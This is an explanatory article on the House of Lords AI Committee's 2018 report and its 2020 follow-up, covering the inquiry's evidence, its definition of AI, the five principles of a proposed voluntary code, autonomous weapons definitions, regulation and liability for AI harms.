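# The House of Lords reports on artificial intelligence, 2018 and 2020

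## The committee, its inquiry and what it meant by artificial intelligence

In 2018 and 2020 two committees of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, published linked reports on what the country should do about artificial intelligence (AI). A temporary committee led by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones published the first, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018. The report's main thesis, as summarised in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), was that Britain would gain most from AI by putting ethics at the centre of its development and use. The committee proposed a voluntary code of conduct with five principles as a starting point and advised against a general AI law. The government replied in June 2018. In December 2020 the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other Lords committees,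 published a follow-up, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*.

### The committee and its evidence

A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament who investigate a subject and publish recommendations. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described from a witness's perspective how the committee calls for written evidence, which anyone can send in, and uses it to plan several months of hearings. The committee can question ministers in public, but it cannot make law, spend public money or give ministers orders. The government answers each report in writing but does not have to follow its recommendations.

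The House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Committee) on 29 June 2017 for a single inquiry. Unlike the permanent Lords committees, a committee of this kind ceases to exist once it has reported, so the Liaison Committee asks, two years later, what ministers did about the recommendations. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page dates the AI follow-up from 30 September 2020 to 25 May 2022. Lord Clement-Jones opened a debate on the Liaison Committee's report on that last day, according to Hansard (2022), the official record of debates. In written evidence to the AI Committee, Andrew Blick had suggested a standing parliamentary committee to oversee the government's own use of AI, modelled on the Commons committee that audits public spending. The peers agreed that someone should hold ministers to account but declined to recommend a permanent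 committee.

The AI Committee had thirteen members. Four were Conservatives (Lord Holmes of Richmond, Viscount Ridley, Baroness Rock and Lord Swinfen), four were Labour (Baroness Bakewell, Lord Giddens, Lord Hollick and Lord Puttnam) and two were Liberal Democrats (Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Grender). The other three were Lord Levene of Portsoken and Lord St John of Bletso, who belonged to no party, and the Bishop of Oxford. Several members declared interests in the subject at the first hearing. Lord Clement-Jones, for example, was a partner in the law firm DLA Piper, and Lord Levene chaired the British arm of the defence company General Dynamics.

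The House of Lords asked its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee turned this remit into five questions for itself and its witnesses. How does AI affect people's everyday lives, and how will that change? What opportunities does it offer the United Kingdom? What are the risks, and how can the country avoid them? How should anyone engage the public responsibly on AI? What ethical issues does AI raise?

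The committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July 2017 and received 223 written submissions, including some from Google, the AI company DeepMind, Amnesty International, the charity Guide Dogs, and the governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea. Between October and December it heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Members visited DeepMind in London in September. In November they went to Cambridge to meet Microsoft's researchers, two start-ups and academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and four days later they saw the BBC's media technology team. In December they joined a round table of AI companies at techUK, the industry's trade body. A data science firm taught them to program a neural network, and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed them in private.

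The evidence was broad for an inquiry that took less than ten months from appointment to report, though people who build or sell AI supplied much of it. The committee noticed this slant in at least one place. Many witnesses connected with AI development complained that films and newspapers had made the public too pessimistic about the technology. Others replied that researchers had themselves exaggerated its promise to win grants.

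### The policy setting in 2017

Government policy kept changing while the committee was taking evidence. In March 2017 ministers had announced an independent review of the British AI industry under Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the company BenevolentAI. When Hall appeared before the committee on 10 October, she could not yet discuss the review's contents. The Hall-Pesenti Review came out five days later. Its 18 recommendations, on skills, adoption, data and research capacity, aimed to make the UK the best place in the world for businesses developing AI. On 27 November the government responded in its Industrial Strategy, a white paper on raising productivity, which made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" and announced several new institutions.

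One was the AI Council, which the review had proposed. This industry-led body would promote AI across the economy. Pesenti told the committee that he wanted a small body drawn from companies, universities and government, which would report each year on the UK's progress against agreed measures. The Office for AI was to support the Council from inside government. Matt Hancock, the minister for digital policy, described the Office as a joint unit of the business and culture departments, staffed by civil servants who would manage AI policy.

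The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) had the harder task of reviewing the existing rules on data and AI, advising ministers on ethical and safe uses, and working with industry on data trusts, which are agreed frameworks under which organisations share data with defined rights and duties. Hancock insisted that the CDEI would not be a regulator, but he cited the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority as a model, and the government planned to establish the CDEI in statute. The AI Committee pointed out that both choices made the CDEI look rather like a regulator, and warned ministers against creating one by accident.

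The Alan Turing Institute, a data science centre founded in 2015, became the national research centre for AI at the same time. The committee welcomed this activity but worried about the number of bodies involved. It asked the Office for AI to coordinate the other bodies under a single national policy framework, with a named Cabinet minister responsible for it.

Earlier British government support for AI had produced little, and the committee commissioned Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, to research that history. In 1973 Sir James Lighthill had reported on the field for the Science Research Council, which had asked for an inquiry after quarrels among AI researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex. Lighthill supported work on automation and on computer simulation of the mind and brain. He was scathing about much of the basic research, and doubted that general-purpose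 AI would arrive in the twentieth century, if at all. Some accounts blame the Lighthill Report for a collapse in British funding. The committee thought it unclear whether the report was to blame, and noted that American enthusiasm for AI cooled independently at about the same time.

The UK launched the Alvey Programme in 1983 in response to Japan's heavy spending on advanced computing. The programme had £350 million over four years, £200 million of it public money, to bring government, universities and industry together. It was meant to make British information technology firms more competitive, but it failed to do so. Its director, Brian Oakley, later said that it had put too much into pure research and too little into turning the results into products. A much smaller scheme in the 1990s introduced companies to neural networks, but it too led to no lasting private investment.

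The AI Committee concluded from this history that policy needed clear short- and long-term aims. Past policy had lacked them, so the benefits could be lost, and without evaluation a policy could not adjust as the technology changed. The committee made a similar complaint about the new bodies of 2017, whose remits it found vague. It was also wary of excitement about AI, which had gone through repeated booms, each followed by an "AI winter" of disappointment. The committee expected investment to hold up better this time because companies were already selling products that used AI, but it did not think the enthusiasm would last indefinitely.

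### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Witnesses gave the committee dozens of definitions of AI. The committee chose the one in the Industrial Strategy white paper: "Technologies with the ability to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". The white paper's examples were seeing, recognising speech and translating languages. The committee added only that AI systems at the time could usually learn or adapt to new experiences or stimuli.

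This is a serviceable working definition, and a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 still uses nearly the same words. The definition's weakness is that it measures machines against human intelligence, which also has no accepted definition, as the committee conceded in a footnote. It is also broad. The addition about learning points to machine learning, in which a program improves from data instead of following rules that a person wrote, but the committee chose not to limit itself to that technique because it might not always dominate the field as it did in 2018.

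The successes that had prompted the inquiry came mostly from deep learning. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple processing units, each of which weighs the signals it receives and passes a signal on if they are strong enough. In an image recogniser, the first layer registers pixels, the next picks out edges, and later layers respond to combinations of edges and then to whole features. The network then produces a label, such as "turtle". Training adjusts the weights until similar inputs give consistent outputs. Learning to label turtles does not enable a network to do other tasks.

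Much of the report therefore rests on a distinction between narrow and general AI. A narrow AI system performs specific tasks within a limited range, perhaps better than a person. The committee used "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system with broad cognitive abilities, which could think, or at least convincingly simulate, everything that a human mind can, and possibly more. It said that it meant narrow AI unless it stated otherwise, since recent progress had been in narrow systems and these would probably affect people most. It wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. In its summary, the committee said that it had discussed superintelligent machines, which would far surpass human thinking, and a world without work, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

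The committee cited one source for the statement about progress, Wooldridge's written evidence. Its members had questioned him about the claim at their first hearing, where he appeared with Hall and with Nick Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017) announced. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Viscount Ridley asked how "no progress" could be reconciled with machines that could now learn without an expert's knowledge built in. Wooldridge replied that all the real advances of the past decade had come on narrow tasks with plenty of data to learn from. He said general AI was "not in sight at the moment", but not impossible.

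Lord Giddens wondered whether the obstacle might be one of logic, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Bostrom argued the other side. He said that in older programs the letter A might stand for "apple" although the computer had no concept of an apple, whereas newer programs learn their representation of an apple from pictures, and a robot could connect it to handling real ones. He agreed that current systems had very little common sense or ability to reason, but said it was "an open question" how far they would improve over the next decade. His view was much less settled than the committee's phrasing, though he did not contradict Wooldridge outright.

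Wooldridge's doubts about conscious machines are weak evidence about general AI as the committee defined it. In the hearing he described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines, and in his later account he again said that he saw no path to "conscious machines". The committee's definition concerns breadth of ability and does not mention consciousness, and a machine might acquire one without the other.

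The judgement that the real risks were mundane drew more support from witnesses, and also more opposition. John Naughton and Toby Walsh, among others, told the committee that talk of superintelligence distracted people from immediate problems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further and said it saw little or no evidence for fears such as human extinction (Wallace, 2017, *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*). On the other side, Beard (2017), with help from colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, devoted one of the three sections of *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* to the possibility that future advances could pose a catastrophic risk, and another to how governments might reduce that risk or make it worse. Elsewhere in Westminster, Bostrom disagreed with earlier speakers at a meeting of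 all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal bodies of MPs and peers, and argued that there was a very real chance of a superior general AI, according to the Cambridge centre's notes.

Critics noticed the omission within days. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) observed that Bostrom had not discussed these dangers in person but that his institute's written evidence was explicit about them. It also cited a survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The objection has force, because slow progress up to 2018 was a reason to think general AI was distant but little guide to how bad the consequences might be or how long preparation would take. The committee had just read the history of two AI winters, however, so it had grounds for discounting confident forecasts.

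The claim about progress is now badly out of date. Wooldridge's 2017 picture of general AI included machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the committee room, which general-purpose models now do routinely. In February 2026, Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that an international scientific assessment had found such systems improving faster than expected (Hansard, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's former chairman, said that he was "increasingly alarmed" and that many experts thought superintelligence could arrive within five to ten years (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government said in an answer that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

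## The five principles and the proposed AI code

Having set superintelligence aside, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote its ethics for systems that companies and public bodies were already starting to use. In paragraph 417 it listed the five principles for its proposed code, which it called the AI code:

1. People should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
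2. AI "should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use AI "to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities".
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that lets them "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside artificial intelligence".
5. Nobody should ever give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

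The committee did not rank these principles or explain what to do when two of them conflict. Most of their practical content has to come from recommendations elsewhere in the report.

### The common good

Hardly any developer would reject the common good as an aim, so the principle means little without specific duties. The committee proposed one such duty, recommending that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if applicants show how others might misuse their work and what they will do to prevent it. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, agreed but said that its reviewers already assessed ethical issues.

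Publication is a harder case than funding. Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence suggested not publishing about 1% of the research on applications with a high risk of misuse. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute preferred guidelines to fixed rules, because a technology such as 3D printing can produce both illegal guns and medical advances. The committee settled for a check at the funding stage, before anyone knows what the research will find.

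The principle also leaves open whose good counts. One witness, Olly Buston, expected automation to benefit most of London and hurt parts of the Midlands and the north of England. The committee asked ministers for a plan to address any such inequality. The ministers pointed to their digital skills programmes and to the Social Mobility Commission, which was then awaiting a new chair.

### Intelligibility and fairness

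Deep neural networks have so many layers that even their developers cannot always tell which factors produced a decision. Witnesses who wanted a remedy asked for "transparency", "interpretability" or "explainability", sometimes using the terms interchangeably. The committee used "intelligibility" for the general idea and distinguished two ways of achieving it.

Technical transparency means that experts can inspect how a system works, for instance by reading its source code. This may not reveal why the system made a particular decision, because the code does not include the data used in that decision. Explainability means that the system can give the information and logic behind a decision in terms a person can follow. The right explanation depends on who is asking. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it chose a certain route, while someone investigating a crash needs far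 more detail.

The committee thought full technical transparency was difficult or even impossible for some systems, and often unhelpful. It still wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to require more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were less accurate (paragraph 99). For citizens and consumers, it generally preferred explainability. The strictest rule it proposed was that nobody should deploy a system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions (paragraph 105). This might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks that could not yet generate such explanations.

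The committee's rule went further than the law because it made no exception for software that only advises a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK bill that accompanied it protected people against significant decisions only if a machine made them alone. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. More often the software advises a person, as in detecting child abuse.

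The rule could keep useful AI out of breast screening. The screening programme sees two million women a year and is short of staff. Two specialists normally read each mammogram, and the Royal College of Radiologists suggested that AI could replace one of them. If the replacement were a deep neural network that found tumours as reliably as a radiologist but could not give its reasons, the rule would prohibit its use, because a missed tumour has a substantial impact on a life. The staff shortage would then continue.

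The Department of Health and Social Care raised a similar objection in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). It said that many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and it feared that the recommendation would interfere with work already under way. Too much emphasis on transparency could "deny patients access to an important component of their care". The department preferred techniques that reduce or bypass the problem of opacity, such as showing how much weight an algorithm gave to each input, or supplying counterfactuals, which state what changes to the inputs would have changed the result. It said that AI would add to doctors' expertise and that patients would still have to give informed consent.

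The two sides may have been closer than this suggests, because the committee never defined a "full and satisfactory" explanation. The system that reads mammograms might meet the requirement if a counterfactual is enough. If the requirement is a complete account of how the network reached its answer, the department was right that the rule would shut out useful tools. Human specialists might not be able to give such an account either, and several witnesses thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than people.

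Computer scientists at Edinburgh had suggested another approach to the committee, licensing critical AI systems that pass standardised tests, regardless of how they work internally. This seems the better safeguard for screening, because tests show how often the tool is wrong and doctors can check a suspicious result with a biopsy. Licensing works less well for a refused loan or a prison sentence, where no later test will reveal the mistake and the person needs reasons to challenge it. The committee accepted that the form of intelligibility should depend on the context and the stakes, but it applied one deployment rule to all these cases.

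A system can explain its decisions clearly and still treat people unfairly. A program that screens job applications, for example, learns from an employer's past choices. If interviewers rejected people because of their age or ethnicity, consciously or not, the program may learn to do the same. The committee noted that bias can come both from data that misrepresent society and from data that accurately record its unfairness. One witness cited investigations of COMPAS, software that several US states use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. These found that it commonly overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones.

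More representative data would correct only the bias that comes from misrepresentation. The committee therefore asked for a publicly funded competition to develop tools for auditing data, which would also test whether a system trained on the data was likely to make prejudicial decisions. It wanted applications by spring 2019. It also wanted developers to come from more varied backgrounds. The government accepted that biased data were a risk and promised to work on the problem with the Alan Turing Institute and to recruit a more diverse workforce, but it did not mention the competition.

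Some unequal treatment is justified. Ansgar Koene gave the committee the example of an algorithm that sets medical priorities and favours frail people because that is part of its task. A code would have to help developers distinguish such cases from prejudice, which it could not do just by using the word "fairness".

### Data rights and privacy

In 2015 DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). They developed Streams, an app to help diagnose acute kidney injury. The trust provided the personal data of about 1.6 million patients for a trial, and DeepMind let the trust use the app free for five years in return for testing it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with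 the Data Protection Act 1998.

Streams did not use AI. The committee said so in its report, and the UK Government stressed it in its reply because the press had widely reported otherwise. Both thought the lessons still applied to AI, since AI developers want the same kind of patient records.

Existing law was enough to condemn what the trust did, so the case is weak evidence that the country needed a new ethical principle and better evidence that hospitals needed help. Doteveryone, a think tank, complained that public bodies lacked the competence to negotiate such agreements and were giving valuable data away. Nicola Perrin of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, confirmed that NHS trusts were making separate deals with different companies. The committee asked NHS England and the National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality, to publish a framework for sharing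 data by the end of 2018. It wanted the framework to cover anonymisation, the value of the data and access for small companies, and it wanted patients to be told how their data was used and allowed to opt out. The government answered that work on such frameworks was in progress but gave no date.

The committee was similarly worried that, under the plans at the time, people would have no say in the decisions of data trusts that held their personal data. It wanted them represented, perhaps through regular consultation, and ministers agreed to consider how to do this.

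Privacy can also conflict with fairness. Sobia Raza of the PHG Foundation, a health policy charity, told the committee that a national set of patient data would reflect the population better than a local one. A developer who follows the advice on bias will therefore want more people's records, but each patient who opts out makes the data less complete. By insisting on the opt-out, the committee in effect put privacy ahead of fairness for any patient who uses it.

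### The right to an education

England's schools adopted a new computing curriculum in 2014, which shifted lessons from using basic software towards coding. Miles Berry, who helped to design it, told the committee that the draft submitted to ministers had gone "much further" on personal morality and technology. One of the draft's aims was for children to learn about the opportunities and risks of digital technology for individuals and society. The committee recommended restoring this material. It also warned the government not to expand computing at the expense of the arts and humanities. The journalist Andrew Orlowski had complained that his children were taught algorithms every week but history only once or twice a term.

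Ministers replied that the curriculum already aimed to make pupils responsible users of technology, and that the computer science GCSE, an exam for 16-year-olds, covered the ethical, legal and environmental effects of digital technology. They also ruled out further changes to the national curriculum for the rest of that parliament, beyond those already announced, which amounted to a refusal. The GCSE is a poor substitute for the missing lessons because it is optional and the committee's principle concerns all citizens.

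More teaching would need more teachers, and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, had found that England met only 68% of its recruitment target for computing teacher training between 2012 and 2017. The government had promised £84 million to train 8,000 computer science teachers. The committee welcomed the money but wanted the government to act more urgently.

The right is harder to honour for adults. Someone who loses a job to automation at fifty is too late to benefit from a better school curriculum, and needs retraining and an income in the meantime. The committee looked to the planned National Retraining Scheme for retraining and asked industry to match the government's funding for it. Ministers were still developing the scheme and had not decided who would pay.

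### The power to hurt, destroy or deceive

The report opens with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI. You phone your bank after a fraud warning, and someone called Sarah helps you order a replacement card. You then realise that Sarah is software that sounds just like a person. You are a little unnerved, but you do not particularly mind, because it got the job done.

Read strictly, the principle forbids Sarah, because the software's name and voice led a customer to believe that a human being was on the line, even if it said nothing false about the card. The committee told the story without objecting. In the recommendation closest to the case, which is narrower than the principle, it asked industry for a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI is making significant or sensitive decisions, which might not include ordering a bank card. The government left businesses to decide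 for themselves, at least for now.

The word "autonomous" narrows the principle further. In the same story, you receive a fake email that imitates your partner's writing style. Spammers sent it using AI as a tool, so the AI had no independent power to deceive.

The meaning of "autonomous" matters a great deal for weapons. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, described several degrees of autonomy to the committee. The Brimstone missile, which British forces use, is given a target in advance but can change course to find it. The American Patriot missile system makes a decision itself and gives a human operator a brief period to override it. A fully autonomous weapon would seek out its own targets. Experts disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales included the Israeli Harpy drone, because it can loiter over an area and decide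 which target to attack. Sharkey thought it was too simple a computer system to count.

In guidance of September 2017, the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system much more strictly, as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It classed a machine that follows predefined rules as merely automated. The ministry also stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Sharkey objected that this definition set the bar so high that it was effectively meaningless.

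The committee compared the ministry's wording with eight other definitions, from seven governments and the Holy See. All eight concerned the degree of human control, and none required the machine to understand anything. The United States, for example, defined a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A drone that searches for targets by itself could therefore be autonomous under the American definition but only automated under the British one, and Britain could build it without breaking its promise.

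Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, gave the committee a reason for the narrower usage. A weapon that looks for certain features is following a predictable program, she argued, and so is not "genuinely autonomous". That may describe the machine fairly, but it does not settle the moral question of whether a person chose the target. The committee concluded that the British definition differed from those used elsewhere, limited the UK's part in international debates and made an agreed definition harder to reach. It asked the government to bring together military and AI experts and align the wording with other countries' within eight months.

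The ministry refused, saying it had "no plans to change the definition" and noting that the United Nations (UN) expert group on these weapons had not yet agreed on one. This was a weak answer, because the committee had just named the British wording as an obstacle to agreement.

The UN debate has since used terms closer to the American ones. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) described the subject of a Geneva conference in November 2026 as weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ministry's 2017 definition would exclude many of these. Support for international rules has also grown. In 2017, 22 countries backed a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By the time of the conference, 130 supported a legally binding agreement of some kind, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

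Before the conference, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The UK did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian. The mandate failed. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Governments instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*.

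### How the code was to work

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to draft the code "with a degree of urgency", with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute. Public bodies and companies that developed or used AI would sign up to it. The code would contain worked examples and checklists for the people who design and operate systems, and would ask organisations to consider setting up an ethics board. Some industries would have their own versions under similar branding.

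Signing would be voluntary, at least at first. An outside body, possibly the CDEI, would check whether signatories kept to the code and advise them how to improve. In extreme cases it could withdraw its seal of approval. If Parliament later decided that AI needed a law, the code could provide the basis for one.

The first argument for this plan was the number of codes that already existed. IBM had three principles and the accounting software company Sage had five. Engineering and standards bodies were writing their own, and the government had published six principles for public sector data scientists in 2016 but had done little with them since. Kriti Sharma of Sage had taken her company's principles to 1,500 developers in London, but she told the committee that such efforts would fail if each company worked alone. After the Royal Free affair, many hospitals and other public bodies were also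 unsure what they could acceptably agree to, and a shared code would make this clear. The investor Eileen Burbidge argued that companies that could show good ethical governance would attract customers more readily.

The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch thought that only legal frameworks and regulation would work. He argued that voluntary measures were impossible because there was "no agreement and precedent for what is and is not acceptable", so people would interpret the same words differently. The five principles are open to this objection, as the cases of Sarah and the mammogram reader show. But legislators would face the same disagreement, and they would have to settle it in law, which is harder to correct than a code. A code with worked examples might have built up the precedents that Lynch said were missing.

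A more serious weakness is enforcement. A company that never signed would lose nothing but the seal, which would matter only if customers looked for it. The committee had evidence that such schemes can fail. When it asked industry to tell consumers about AI decisions, it warned against repeating AdChoices, an online advertising scheme that it called "largely ineffective". The chip maker Nvidia also had ethical principles, but one of its directors, Timothy Lanfear, struggled to answer when the committee asked how the company ensured that staff complied with them.

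Holmes, a member of the committee, later came to favour legislation. In a speech to the Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, he said of AI in general that "it is time to legislate", and thought this especially true of autonomous weapons.

The UK government did not commit to writing the code. It answered nine recommendations about the CDEI together, explaining that it was still setting up the Centre and would soon consult the public on its role. It said the committee's ideas would make an "invaluable contribution" to this work. Ministers added that many of the ethical issues were not new, though AI amplified them, and that the CDEI would choose its projects after the consultation. The response prints this passage twice, and neither version mentions a code, a seal of approval or a deadline. Ministers had some excuse for waiting, since the body meant to draft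 the code did not yet exist. The Liaison Committee was still calling for ethical standards in 2020, and the government did not publish its own AI principles until 2023.

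## Who should regulate AI, and what the government accepted

The AI code would bind only the organisations that signed it, so the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also had to decide whether Parliament should pass an AI law that applied to everyone. Some witnesses thought existing law could be enough, some wanted the government to act at once, and others preferred to proceed in stages (paragraphs 373 to 383).

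TechUK, which represented over 950 companies, argued that most worries about AI were really worries about data, which data protection law already covered. The Law Society of England and Wales saw no obvious reason for new legislation and advised waiting until the technology had developed further. Sarah Morley and David Lawrence of Newcastle University's law school disagreed and told the committee that the country urgently needed rules for AI and the companies that create it. The law firm Baker McKenzie recommended a staged approach, in which ministers would promote ethical frameworks and plan any legislation carefully instead of rushing it through after an accident.

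The committee came down on the side of caution. "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", it concluded in paragraph 386.

### The case against a general AI law

AI is usually part of a product or service that some law already covers. The financial regulator oversees a bank's lending software, for example, whether or not the software uses machine learning. Computer scientists at Edinburgh made this point, and Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute added that laws on faulty products and malicious code already existed. The law professor Chris Reed thought it was impossible to write one regime for all AI.

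The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a non-profit group, objected that nobody could guarantee that algorithms were unbiased, and that waiting would prolong injustice. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns for civil liberties, wanted an independent body to examine the technology itself. Their concerns had some merit in the case of software that screens job applications, because no sector regulator oversees hiring. Equality law applies, but a rejected applicant would need evidence of bias that only the employer or the software supplier holds, so illegal discrimination can go undetected.

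Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at Surrey, warned that if a law covered only "AI" software, some companies would stop calling their products AI. This is a good reason not to attach legal duties to the label, but a poor one for having no general law, because Parliament can attach duties to what software does. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, for example, already applied whatever technique the machine used.

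Detailed rules could also be almost obsolete by the time they were enacted, according to the law firm Kemp Little. ORBIT, an observatory for responsible research in computing, agreed that the technology was too volatile for straightforward legislation, but still wanted an AI regulator that could develop standards as the technology changed and then enforce them. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, replied that a new regulator might overlap with many others, and that it would be better to teach the existing ones about AI. The overlap would be considerable in banking or medicine, but much smaller in recruitment.

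Some witnesses feared that early rules would deter innovation. Joseph Reger of Fujitsu called AI "a competitive race" and said it did not need regulation. The law firm Bristows argued that regulation could speed up adoption by increasing public trust, as it had in aviation. Aviation shows that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but it has its own rules and regulators, so the example supports sector regulation at least as well as it supports a general AI law.

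In a Lords debate on the report on 19 November 2018, Lord Freyberg quoted the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi's reply to opponents of regulation, who say both that it cannot keep up with technology and that it will destroy innovation: "logically, it can't be both" (Hansard, 2018). Both can be true, though, because a rule may burden the products that existed when Parliament passed it and still miss the harms caused by later ones.

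The committee's last reason was that few witnesses could say what specific regulation they wanted. This is a weak reason, because the committee itself said that high-impact AI systems in every sector must be able to explain their decisions. It could have proposed a law to enforce that rule, but did not.

These arguments justify waiting before passing a single detailed statute, but they are much weaker reasons not to create a small body for the areas that no sector regulator covers.

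### What the committee wanted instead

The committee wanted existing regulators to take responsibility for AI in their own sectors. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) faced the most pressing demands, because machine learning depends on data and the data protection rules were also changing. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said this felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car". The committee recommended asking the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, how to make sure the ICO and other regulators had enough money.

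The committee also asked the Office for AI and the CDEI to identify any gaps in existing regulation. It had therefore rejected a general law before anyone had looked systematically for those gaps, though the words "at this stage" left room to reconsider.

The proposed national policy framework, with its named Cabinet minister, mattered more because many regulators would oversee AI. The new AI bodies would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter. The public would know where to take complaints about AI that did not concern their data. Every year the government would report to Parliament on its AI policies and the committee's recommendations, and compare its progress with that of other countries.

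### Liability when AI causes harm

Someone who sues for negligence must normally show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. Kemp Little told the committee that AI challenged both tests "in a fundamental way". If a hospital's diagnostic software kept learning from new scans and began to miss one kind of tumour, the supplier might say that the software worked when the hospital bought it, and the hospital might say that it could not have noticed the change.

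Reed was less worried. He argued that the law always applies to people and how they use technology, so a court will find somebody liable or not liable. But he admitted that the necessary information might have to come from designers in another country, which would make a case "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, replied that by the time a court found a solution, somebody would already have been harmed. The two positions are compatible, because courts can always reach a verdict but may do so too late to help a patient.

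Businesses were divided too. Mark Taylor of Dyson did not expect his company's products to fall outside existing law, whereas the technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch thought that companies would hesitate to adopt AI until liability and insurance were settled. In February 2017, the European Parliament had already called for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for accidents involving self-driving cars. It had also asked the European Commission to consider giving robots a legal status.

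The committee could not tell whether the law needed to change, so it asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine the question and recommend remedies "as soon as possible". The UK Government welcomed the idea but did not ask the Law Commission to start. It said the new AI bodies would consider the committee's concerns and consult the Law Commission "as appropriate".

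The Law Commission published a general discussion paper, *AI and the Law* (2025), more than seven years after the request. It deals with causation, opacity and who might be liable. It warns that there may be cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm that an AI system causes, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. It also raises the "perhaps radical" option of making AI systems legal persons. It contains no proposals for reform, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. The committee had wanted a judgement on whether the law was adequate, but the paper mostly sets out the questions.

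The Law Commission has gone further on narrower subjects. It had already completed work on automated vehicles, as Steptoe's *AI and the Law* notes. It is now reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. The review's terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), call the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page describes a consultation, open until 14 January 2027, which provisionally proposes that "product" should include AI systems, even those supplied digitally. The patient in the example could then claim against the supplier by showing that the software was defective and caused the injury, without proving carelessness.

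The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has drafted a statement of how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. The statement covers physical harm, professional negligence, defamation and false statements by chatbots, and the consultation on it ended in February 2026, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, in the taskforce's view, an AI system cannot itself be legally responsible, but people and businesses can be liable in a range of situations. This is close to what Reed told the committee. The Law Commission's assessment of the 1987 Act suggests that Yeung was also right to doubt whether the law had adapted.

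### Leading on ethics and the London summit

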